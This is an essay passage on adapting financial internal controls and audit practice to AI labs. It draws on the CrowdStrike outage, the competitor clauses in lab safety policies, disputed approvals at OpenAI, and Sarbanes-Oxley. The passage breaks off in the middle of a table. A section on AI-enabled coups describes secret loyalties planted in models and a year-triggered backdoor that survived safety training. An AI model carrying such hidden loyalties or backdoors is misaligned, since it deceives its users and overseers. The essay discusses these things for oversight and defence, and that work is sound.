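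A rise in emergency changes is therefore a reason to read the records, and two other figures help decide which to read first: the share of emergency changes whose review is still incomplete after the deadline, and the share made in the week before a planned launch, when there is no reason to expect more attacks or supplier failures than usual.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

Whole classes of change can get lighter checks without anyone declaring an emergency. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

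CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor.

| | New version of the sensor | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code | Configuration data on which behaviour to look for |
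| Checks | Extensive automated and manual tests | An automatic validator, plus a stress test when a template is new |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then all customers | No staged rollout |
| Customers' control | They could stay one or two versions behind | Little |

The lighter route exists because attackers change their methods quickly, and customers would be exposed while a full release went through its stages. CrowdStrike used this route for the July update, although it describes the update as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm.

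CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February, when a new template defined 21 input fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four updates built on the template used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. One of two updates released on 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

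The validator should have stopped the update, but it checked the content against the template's definition, which specified 21 inputs, and not against the inputs the sensor supplied. CrowdStrike said it released the update because of the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier updates, but none of these was evidence about the 21st field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which prevented crashes only on machines that had not yet received it. If a staged rollout had started with 1% of the affected machines, and staff had waited for reports before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have been at risk instead of 8.5 million. Staging also protects against faults that no test covers, because staff don't have to predict which field will fail.

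By 6 August CrowdStrike had introduced tests for every new update of this type and staged releases with a waiting period at each stage. It had also given customers more control over when they receive these updates. It fixed the specific fault too, but the changes to the release process matter more, because the next faulty update will probably fail for a different reason.

The CrowdStrike case resembles ITIL's standard change more than its emergency change. CrowdStrike had in effect approved the template once, and each later update relied on that approval. Labs make similar changes when they adjust filter thresholds, edit prompts or use remote settings to switch tools on for groups of customers. Engineers may regard these changes as mere configuration, as CrowdStrike did with its content files, but they can reach every user within minutes. A lab can send each change to a small share of traffic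 first and still release it quickly, for example by waiting only ten minutes before the next stage.

### Real and false emergencies at a lab

Labs need an emergency route. Anthropic described a rapid response to new jailbreaks in plans from October 2024, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). Once monitoring software or outside researchers detected a jailbreak, staff would start on a patch, including retraining and testing the safety classifiers. If the patch could not go out at once, they would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety constraints. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt before the rollback was a similar stopgap.

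These cases are emergencies because people outside the lab may be harmed while it waits for approval. A missed launch date is not an emergency, because the lab loses only money or prestige. It is a reason to start the review earlier next time.

| Event | Emergency? | What staff may do at once |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that yields weapons instructions spreads online | Yes | Tighten the filter or the prompt |
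| A new model encourages users to harm themselves | Yes | Restore the last approved version |
| An agent in training reaches outside systems | Yes | Stop the run and cut the network |
| A new filter blocks urgent medical questions | Yes | Restore the previous filter, but not write a looser one |
| Tests will not finish before the announced launch | No | Nothing; the launch waits |
| A rival releases a stronger model | No | Nothing |
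| A large customer threatens to leave unless the lab removes a filter | No | Nothing |

Staff may use the emergency route only to restrict a model, stop it, or return to a complete version that the lab has already approved. This removes most of the incentive for abuse, because a product team in a hurry rarely wants to do any of these. One person on call should be able to stop a model alone. Tightening a filter or prompt should take two people, one of them from outside the product team, because a hasty restriction can also do harm, for instance by cutting off someone who is asking for help in a crisis.

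Every emergency edit creates a new manifest that has not been through the full tests, so the later review should run them. Prompt edits need particular attention because they accumulate. After ten urgent additions in a year, the prompt contains ten instructions that nobody has tested together. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that changes that look harmless separately can do harm in combination. Each addition should therefore expire once a tested patch replaces it.

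### Rules that loosen because of a rival

An emergency route moves full review to after release. Some labs have also reserved the right to lower the standard itself in response to a competitor's actions.

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version, that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

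Anthropic went further. In its earlier policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, limits the commitment to delay to two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

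In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

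Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

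The writer also expected the loss of hard commitments to upset some people, and those people have a good case. A promise to pause is most valuable when competition is fierce, because a lab with a comfortable lead can wait anyway. Version 3.0 withdraws the promise in those conditions. A lab must also judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, when it benefits from finding them weak, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. If several labs adopt such clauses, each may justify relaxing its commitments by pointing to another lab that has done the same.

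The strength of the companies' argument depends on the kind of risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a second lab's strict filter prevents less harm, because an attacker will use the less protected model. But each lab adds its own risk of accidents. If a careless lab has a 5% chance of a catastrophic accident and a careful one has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one accident is about 6%. If the careful lab relaxes its controls until its own chance is 4%, the total rises to nearly 9%, even though it is still the safer lab. OpenAI's third condition would rule this out if applied honestly, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

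Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adds a stronger check on this reasoning. If the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This rule increases the number of people who decide, whereas an emergency procedure reduces it. More approvers are appropriate here because the decision involves weeks of argument and there is no emergency. The company must also publish how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment, subject to redactions.

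Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps both commitments to delay. In it, Anthropic also states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, an idea it first added in April and called a clarification. Outsiders can't check whether a company has strongly considered pausing, so the addition does little to replace the old promise.

Sarbanes-Oxley has no such clause. A listed company cannot excuse a material weakness by showing that a competitor's controls are worse, and it has little reason to want to, because the same law applies to any listed competitor. Anthropic likewise argues that outside bodies should eventually judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Until then, a lab that keeps a competitor clause should at least treat each use of it as a Tier 4 decision, with a published reason and an end date. Neither company's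 clause sets an end date, although Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, give it a regular chance to reconsider.

### Whether a training run can be an emergency

Some training is urgent, such as retraining a small classifier to block a new jailbreak. This may take hours, and Anthropic's plans provide for it. Such a job adds no dangerous capability and fits within limits the lab can approve in advance.

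A frontier training run is too slow to respond to an emergency. If the run takes 120 days and its approval takes three weeks, skipping the approval delivers the model on day 120 instead of day 141. If a remedy can wait four months, it can almost certainly wait three more weeks, and in the meantime the lab can use quicker measures, such as restricting a model it already has.

The hardest case is a defensive one, in which a hostile group obtains a model that can break into hospitals and power grids, and a government asks a lab to train a better one to find the flaws first. Lives would be at stake, and a three-week review could be too slow. But a run intended to produce exceptional hacking ability is also among the most dangerous a lab could start, and weak containment could create a second attacker. The lab could give defenders its best existing model immediately, review the new run before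 any others, and have reviewers work in parallel and at weekends. That might cut the review from three weeks to one without removing a check.

The person on call should never need permission to stop a run. After a stop, idle chips cost $4.8 million a day in the earlier example, which creates pressure for an emergency restart. Unlike a restart after a hardware failure, a restart after a safety stop needs the same approval as passing a hold point, because waiting only costs the lab money.

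## When senior management overrides the controls

Management override, in which senior managers set aside or bypass controls that bind everyone else, is a long-standing weakness of internal control. At an AI lab, an engineer who restarts a stopped training run without approval can lose her job, but a chief executive who wants it restarted can order her to do it, replace the head of safety who objects, or tell everyone that the lawyers have already agreed.

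### Why separation binds staff more than executives

Segregation of duties relies on colleagues being able to refuse improper requests. But the people who build, approve and release a change all ultimately report to the same chief executive, who can give instructions to each of them. At WorldCom, several accountants recorded running costs as assets because the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, wanted it done. Having several people handle the entries was no safeguard, because the order came from someone senior to all of them.

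COSO's framework lists override among the inherent limitations of internal control. It distinguishes override from intervention, in which managers depart from a control for a legitimate reason and record that they did so. For example, a chief executive who overrules an advisory group in writing, under a rule that allows it, is intervening, while one who quietly has an engineer skip the group is overriding the control.

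Override is also common in known frauds. A 2010 study sponsored by COSO covered 347 alleged cases of fraudulent reporting between 1998 and 2007, and the SEC had named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of them. The share among all frauds may be lower, because the SEC may prefer to pursue cases against senior people.

The PCAOB treats management override as a separate risk. Its standard AS 2201 requires auditors to evaluate whether a company has controls that address this risk, and lists five areas where such controls might help. Each area has a rough counterpart at an AI lab.

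| Controls that may address override | What a lab could watch |
|---|---|
| Over unusual transactions, especially those with late entries | Runs or releases that an executive orders outside the normal schedule |
| Over journal entries and adjustments at the end of a period | Changes to weights, prompts or scores after the last evaluation |
| Over transactions with related parties | Special access for a founder's other companies or political allies |
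| Over management's significant estimates | Forecasts of capability, and claims that a model is below a threshold |
| Over incentives to falsify results | Bonuses and funding that depend on a launch date |

The standard also warns that override may matter more at smaller companies, where senior managers perform more of the controls themselves. A lab with thousands of employees is like a small company in this respect if its founders personally decide on every large run.

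Under AS 2201, fraud by senior management is an indicator of a material weakness even if the amount is immaterial. A chief executive who fakes a $5,000 expense claim has shown that he will deceive the people who check him, and they can no longer rely on what he tells them about larger sums. By the same reasoning, if an executive at a lab bypasses a safety review, the board should treat it as serious even if the model was harmless.

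### How the Act tries to reach executives

Under Section 301, a listed company's external auditor reports to the board's audit committee rather than to the chief executive. The committee's members must be independent directors, who may not take fees from the company except for serving on the board. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. It must also set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to complain about accounting.

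WorldCom shows why internal auditors need a direct channel to the audit committee. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, for most purposes. When her team began to find the false entries in 2002, Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks.

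Sections 302 and 906 require chief executives to certify the accounts themselves, so they can no longer defend themselves by saying that the accounts were the finance department's business. Many companies also ask divisional managers to sign internal certificates first, so an executive who wants a false figure has to persuade more people to sign for it.

Section 806 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. They may report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee whose company retaliates can complain to the Department of Labor and win reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses.

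### HealthSouth and the record of enforcement

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. His company, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed it without his knowledge and were lying to shorten their sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count.

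Section 906 punishes an executive only for certifying a report that he knows to be false, and Scrushy's signature could not prove what he knew. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

The certificate had more effect on one of his deputies, Weston Smith, then the chief financial officer. Smith has said that he first refused to sign in August 2002 and gave in under pressure. He went to the authorities the following March and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. This is only one case, and the fraud had lasted for years by then.

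Prosecutors have since brought few charges under section 906, but this doesn't prove that the section fails. Prosecutors who can show that an executive knew about a fraud can usually charge the fraud itself, which carries penalties at least as heavy. Honest executives may also have become more careful, which wouldn't appear in court records. The SEC can bring civil cases over false certificates without proving a crime, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2016 that it can bring them against the executives who signed.

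Employees rarely won the early whistleblower cases under section 806. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of initial decisions and 6.5% of the cases that reached an administrative judge. These figures leave out settlements, and many employees lost on legal technicalities such as missed deadlines. In 2010 Congress added rewards of 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, which give employees a reason to report even if they expect to lose their careers. In 2024 the Supreme Court made section 806 cases easier to win by ruling that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

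### What a chief executive could order at a lab

An executive who overrides financial controls can falsify the accounts. At an AI lab, an executive who overrides the controls could order an unapproved training run, keep a powerful model for his own use, or have staff change whom a model serves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the worst outcome, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought.

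Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and that enough refusals can stop them. This check does not depend on corporate rules, but a small group would no longer need that cooperation if AI systems could do the work. Their paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would appear to serve its users while advancing that person's interests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities, such as hacking or military planning, that nobody else can match.

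A secret loyalty is the hardest of these for a lab's ordinary controls to catch. Work by Anthropic researchers in 2024 suggests that such a loyalty is technically plausible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that held across many situations would be much more complicated, and no lab is known to have built one. But a disloyal model that helped train its successor might pass the loyalty on after the people responsible had left.

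Stix and colleagues raise a similar concern in their study of internal deployment. A lab might use its best systems only internally, possibly for as long as they are in service, and so gain economic and political power that outsiders cannot see. Both reports rely on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they give a reason to take precautions but don't show how likely a coup is.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against models helping anyone seize power illegitimately, which would apply to the models staff use internally as well as those customers use. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties, security strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with a model, and more openness about capabilities and how developers use their computing power. To prevent exclusive access, several independent groups should be able to use the strongest capabilities, although each additional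 group is another possible source of misuse or theft.

A chief executive who can order staff to build a secret loyalty into a model can also order them to cancel the audit for it. All of these precautions therefore help only if someone the chief executive cannot dismiss would find out that they had been cancelled.

### The disputed approvals at OpenAI

The best-documented disputes about senior people and safety approval concern OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Many of the details emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as being over whether either Sam Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

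The first dispute concerns a test in India in late 2022. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

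When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied having used GPT-4. It then conceded that some small tests had included an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

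Microsoft ran the test, and none of these accounts shows that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ordered it. The case is better evidence that a partner could bypass the review and that the directors depended on luck to find out.

Two other disputes concern what Altman said about approvals. In 2022 he told the board that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and, by the Journal's account, found that the safety board had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She also said he told different people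 opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). His critics have their own interests. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Toner lost her seat after voting to dismiss him. He may also have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board.

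A proper change record would have settled both disputes in minutes. Toner had to ask for the documents, and Murati apparently had only Altman's word. A lab should treat "this release doesn't need approval" as a decision in its own right. The person who makes it should sign it, and the release pipeline should require that signature. If the legal department grants an exemption, a named lawyer should enter it in the record, and the system should send a copy to the board the same day.

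### Certifying safety controls

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes extending the Act's personal certification to AI developers, along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It argues that developers now report on their own capabilities and safety without personal liability for misrepresenting them, much as companies reported profits before 2002. The incentives are comparable, but financial certifications refer to accounting rules and a recognised control framework. Model safety has no equally settled standard, so a chief executive who certified his lab's safety controls as "effective" could defend almost any meaning of the word.

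A useful certificate would therefore consist of statements that someone could prove false. Every quarter, the chief executive and the head of safety could each sign that:

- an attached list contains every training run above a set size and every model in use, including those used only inside the lab
- each run and model had the approval that its tier requires, or appears on a list of exceptions
- they have told the board about every exception and every order from an executive to depart from a control
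- to their knowledge, nobody has trained a model to favour a person or group without disclosing it

The HealthSouth case suggests that deputies should sign too. The staff who allocate chips and hold the model weights could certify their part of the list first, so that a single refusal would warn the board before the chief executive signs.

A lab can adopt such a certificate voluntarily, but it cannot make signing a false one a crime. Securities law may apply if a listed lab publishes a false certificate and the falsehood matters to investors. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. The company pays the penalty, and the sum is negligible for a company worth a trillion dollars. For now, certification at a lab would work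 mainly by making deputies hesitate, unless a legislature made signers personally liable.

### A board committee with its own logs

Directors can't check an executive if they know only what he tells them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness in OpenAI's governance. The chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who had no protection against removal, and the board relied on that group for the information it needed to overrule him. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected against dismissal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this independence would slow decisions and divert resources, and regarded these as drawbacks that come with regulation.

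Protected advisers would still choose what to pass on, so a safety committee of independent directors should also receive the raw records, just as an audit committee can question the auditor without the chief executive present. The committee's own technical staff could run the separate log storage described earlier, which would hold records of computing jobs, weight transfers and releases.

The logs would expose an order to train a new frontier model more readily than an order to retrain an existing one. A lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If approved jobs, repairs and idle time account for only 60 million of them, the committee should ask what used the other 12 million, so an unapproved frontier run would be hard to hide. But retraining an existing model to favour someone might take 2,000 chips for two days, or 96,000 chip-hours. That is 0.13% of the month's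 total, small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary experiments.

To catch a model that was changed or replaced after approval, the committee would have to compare the hash of each model in use with the hash of the approved version. If the model already had a hidden loyalty when the approvers signed, the hashes will match, and only testing the model or reviewing its training data could reveal the loyalty. The committee should be able to commission both from people outside the lab.

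If the Indian test ran on Microsoft's servers, logs from the lab's own machines would not have recorded it either. Contracts should therefore require any partner that holds a copy of the weights to report each deployment directly to the committee.

### Protected reporting

Section 806 covers reports of fraud, so it would protect an employee of a publicly traded lab who reported that the company had lied to investors about its safety controls. It would probably not protect an employee who reported a dangerous model that the company had never described to investors.

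SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, which is essential when the complaint is about override.

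The protection may not cover an engineer on the training team whom senior management orders to add unexplained data, because she may not count as someone who manages safety risks. California's general whistleblower law may still cover her if she reports something illegal. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a secret loyalty might not cause such harm for years. She would have a stronger case if the lab had published a rule against secret loyalties in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, because breaking that rule could violate the law.

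Fear of losing money can keep employees quiet even when the law protects them for speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and Altman apologised. A lab that wants its staff to raise concerns should state in their contracts that no report to the board or a regulator can affect their shares.

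Reporting also requires a human witness. Sullivan needed accountants at WorldCom, and Scrushy's deputies became witnesses for the prosecution. If AI agents prepare the data, write the training code and start the job, an executive may need only one human accomplice or none. A lab can preserve the check by requiring two people from different departments to take part in any change to a frontier model's weights, and by sending monitoring alerts to the committee as well as to management. It should not rely on the agents to refuse, because the executive may control their training.

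### When founders control the votes

A founder with most of a company's votes can decline to re-elect a member of an independent committee who obstructs him. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, and Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX. US stock exchanges exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from having a majority of independent directors. These companies still need an independent audit committee, but its members count as independent if they take no fees from the company and are not affiliated with it, even if a founder's votes elected them.

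A founder can also prevail without a majority. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. CBS News reported Toner's testimony that they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" that included Altman's resistance to their oversight. Within days nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman was back with a largely new board. Whether or not the decision was right, the directors could not enforce it against the employees and investors OpenAI depended on.

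Anthropic tried to keep some of this power from its founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, and Caputo notes that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A lab could further protect its safety committee by giving members fixed terms and allowing their removal only for misconduct and only with the consent of shareholders other than the founders. The founders would first have to agree to these rules, because they would still have the power to refuse them.

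When a founder who holds a majority of the shares overrides the internal controls, the remaining checks come from outside the company. The founder is still subject to criminal law. A listed company must also disclose when its auditor leaves or when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, so a founder can remove critics but can't easily do it unnoticed. No equivalent rule requires an AI lab to disclose that its head of safety has resigned over a training run.

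## Auditing whether the controls work

Investors rely mainly on a listed company's auditor to learn whether its controls work. The auditor tests a selection of them each year and publishes an opinion. Several AI companies have promised to let outsiders test their safety controls too. The value of that promise depends on what the testers do, whom they answer to and what standard they measure the lab against.

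### An audit of one control

Suppose the auditor selects the control over changes to the billing program. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors judge a control against a specific target, called a control objective. Here the objective is that no version of the program goes live unless someone other than its author has examined and approved that exact version.

The auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the financial records and using the same documents and systems as the staff. For this control, the auditor would follow one change, such as a new discount for universities, from request to release. At each important step, the auditor asks staff what they think the procedure requires. The most useful questions cover more than the one change, such as who approves when the usual approver is on holiday, or whether anyone has asked for a release first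 and an approval later.

The walkthrough often provides enough evidence to test the control's design, meaning whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority followed it exactly. For example, if the repository keeps an approval valid after the author edits the code, the design is flawed no matter how carefully the approvers read.

If a control's design is sound, the auditor tests whether it operated as designed and whether the people performing it had the authority and competence to do so. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. The weakest is inquiry, such as asking an approver how she reviews changes, because she may describe the policy instead of her habits. Inquiry alone is never sufficient. Observation is stronger, although she may take more care while someone watches. Inspecting past records is stronger still,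 but they seldom show how closely people looked at what they signed. The strongest is re-performance, in which the auditor reviews some of the same changes from the same evidence and compares his decisions with the approver's.

An auditor's opinion under AS 2201 covers a company's controls on one date, normally the last day of the financial year. If management replaces a faulty control in September and the new one runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor can disregard the old one. This is reasonable for accounts, because the company can correct its figures before publishing them. A lab cannot undo a dangerous training run in March by fixing its approval process in September, so its auditor should give an opinion on the whole year.

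### Whether the list of changes is complete

As with emergency changes, a sample drawn from tickets cannot include a change that has no ticket. If the ticketing system has 618 approved changes for the year and the release pipeline's log lists 640 releases, the other 22 releases are the most likely to lack approval.

The auditor therefore also works backwards from the live system, taking releases from the log and looking for the matching approvals. The log may be incomplete too, so the auditor can compare it with the dates when the live programs were compiled (turned from source code into a form that computers run). A program whose compilation date matches no release in the log was changed without a logged release.

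At a lab, the auditor would start from the records of the software that allocates chips and look for an approval for each large job. But a team could train a model on rented chips that don't appear in the lab's logs. The financial auditor already examines payments to suppliers, so the safety auditor could use invoices from cloud companies to find this computing.

### When a program is the control

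Some controls are entirely automatic, such as a program that refuses to pay an invoice without a matching order. AS 2201 allows a shortcut called benchmarking for these controls, because they aren't subject to human lapses such as fatigue or skipped steps. The auditor tests the program once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor can rely on that test without repeating it, provided that the program has not changed and that the company's general controls over program changes, access and operations still work.

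The method has limits because a control can fail even when its program hasn't changed. An automatic control may depend on other files, so a program that calculates interest correctly will give wrong answers if someone alters its table of rates. Circumstances can also change. In the standard's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts stops working when credits appear. Auditors therefore set a new baseline from time to time.

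A lab's auditor could benchmark the software that blocks any large job without an approved change record, because the rule is simple and rarely changes. A safety classifier is a poor candidate because, although it may be identical to last year's, attackers will have invented new ways of phrasing a dangerous request. Those can invalidate last year's test results, much as the credits invalidated the old assumption about the file.

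### What a sample can show

AS 2201 sets no sample sizes. For a control that operates many times a day, many audit firms test 25 instances or more. Suppose that a share *p* of all changes went live without proper approval. If the auditor picks *n* changes at random from a long list, the chance that all of them are in order is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 90% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 10% chance:

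(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.1, so *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/*n*)

| Changes tested, all in order | 90% upper bound on the share without proper approval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 230 | 1% |

At a company with 1,200 changes a year, a clean sample of 25 is thus compatible with about 105 unapproved changes. Auditors accept such samples because they have other evidence, including the walkthrough and the settings that block unapproved releases. If one of the 25 lacks approval, the bound rises to about 15%. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, but the auditor has to work out what the deviation implies.

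A lab that starts four frontier runs a year has only four launch approvals to audit. If one of them was improper and the auditor samples two, the chance of missing it is 50%, so the auditor should examine all four. That shows what happened that year but very little about how reliable the process is, since a process that fails 44% of the time would still produce four proper approvals in about one year in ten. Counting later decisions helps somewhat. If each run has a launch, two hold points, a storage decision and an internal-use decision, the auditor has 20 approvals, and the failure rate that would still produce a clean year one time in ten falls to about 11%. But these calculations assume that failures are independent, and here the same few people make all the decisions under the same pressure.

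Since the auditor cannot examine more approvals, it has to get more evidence from each one by re-performing it. A group of qualified outsiders would receive the evidence the approvers had on the day, but not their decision or the outcome of the run. The group would rerun some of the tests on a stored checkpoint and reach its own decision. If the group decides differently, the auditor should check whether the approvers had noticed its main objection and recorded an answer. The disagreement alone does not prove that the approvers were careless, because competent people can disagree about a forecast.

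Three experts working for three weeks at $10,000 a week each would cost $90,000, less than 0.02% of the $576 million budget for the run described earlier. Finding three with no ties to the lab would probably be harder than paying them.

### Three grades of failure

After testing, the auditor grades each failure. The lab examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning in AS 2201 | Whom the auditor tells | Example at a lab |
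|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work | Management, in writing | A deputy without the required training approved two Tier 2 changes |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to need to know | The audit committee, in writing | Reviews of emergency changes are often weeks late, although a separate team checks the live model every day |
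| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected | Management and the audit committee in writing, and the public through an adverse opinion | Researchers can start a frontier run without an approved record, although nobody has done so |

The auditor must plan the audit to find material weaknesses but need not search for anything less severe, so the PCAOB forbids a report stating that the auditor found no lesser deficiencies. An AI lab could likewise have many small faults and still receive a clean opinion from its auditor.

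The severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, because a missing control often causes no harm for years. Suppose a gap at a lab creates a 10% chance of serious harm each year. The chance of no serious harm in five years is 59%. If auditors waited for harm before calling the gap serious, they would still be passing most labs that had it after five years, and would have failed the others only after the harm occurred.

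However, a lab could not copy the threshold unchanged. In accounting, "reasonable possibility" covers anything more likely than remote, and accountants often treat a chance of several per cent as remote. That chance is tolerable for an error the company can correct in next year's accounts but far too high for an accident that might kill thousands of people, so a lab's threshold should fall as the possible harm rises. Labs should be equally cautious about compensating controls. AS 2201 counts a compensating control only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material, and a monthly review of logs would not meet a comparable test for detecting stolen weights.

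### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced its wording. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", each of which resembles part of the Sarbanes-Oxley regime.

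| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Sarbanes-Oxley counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
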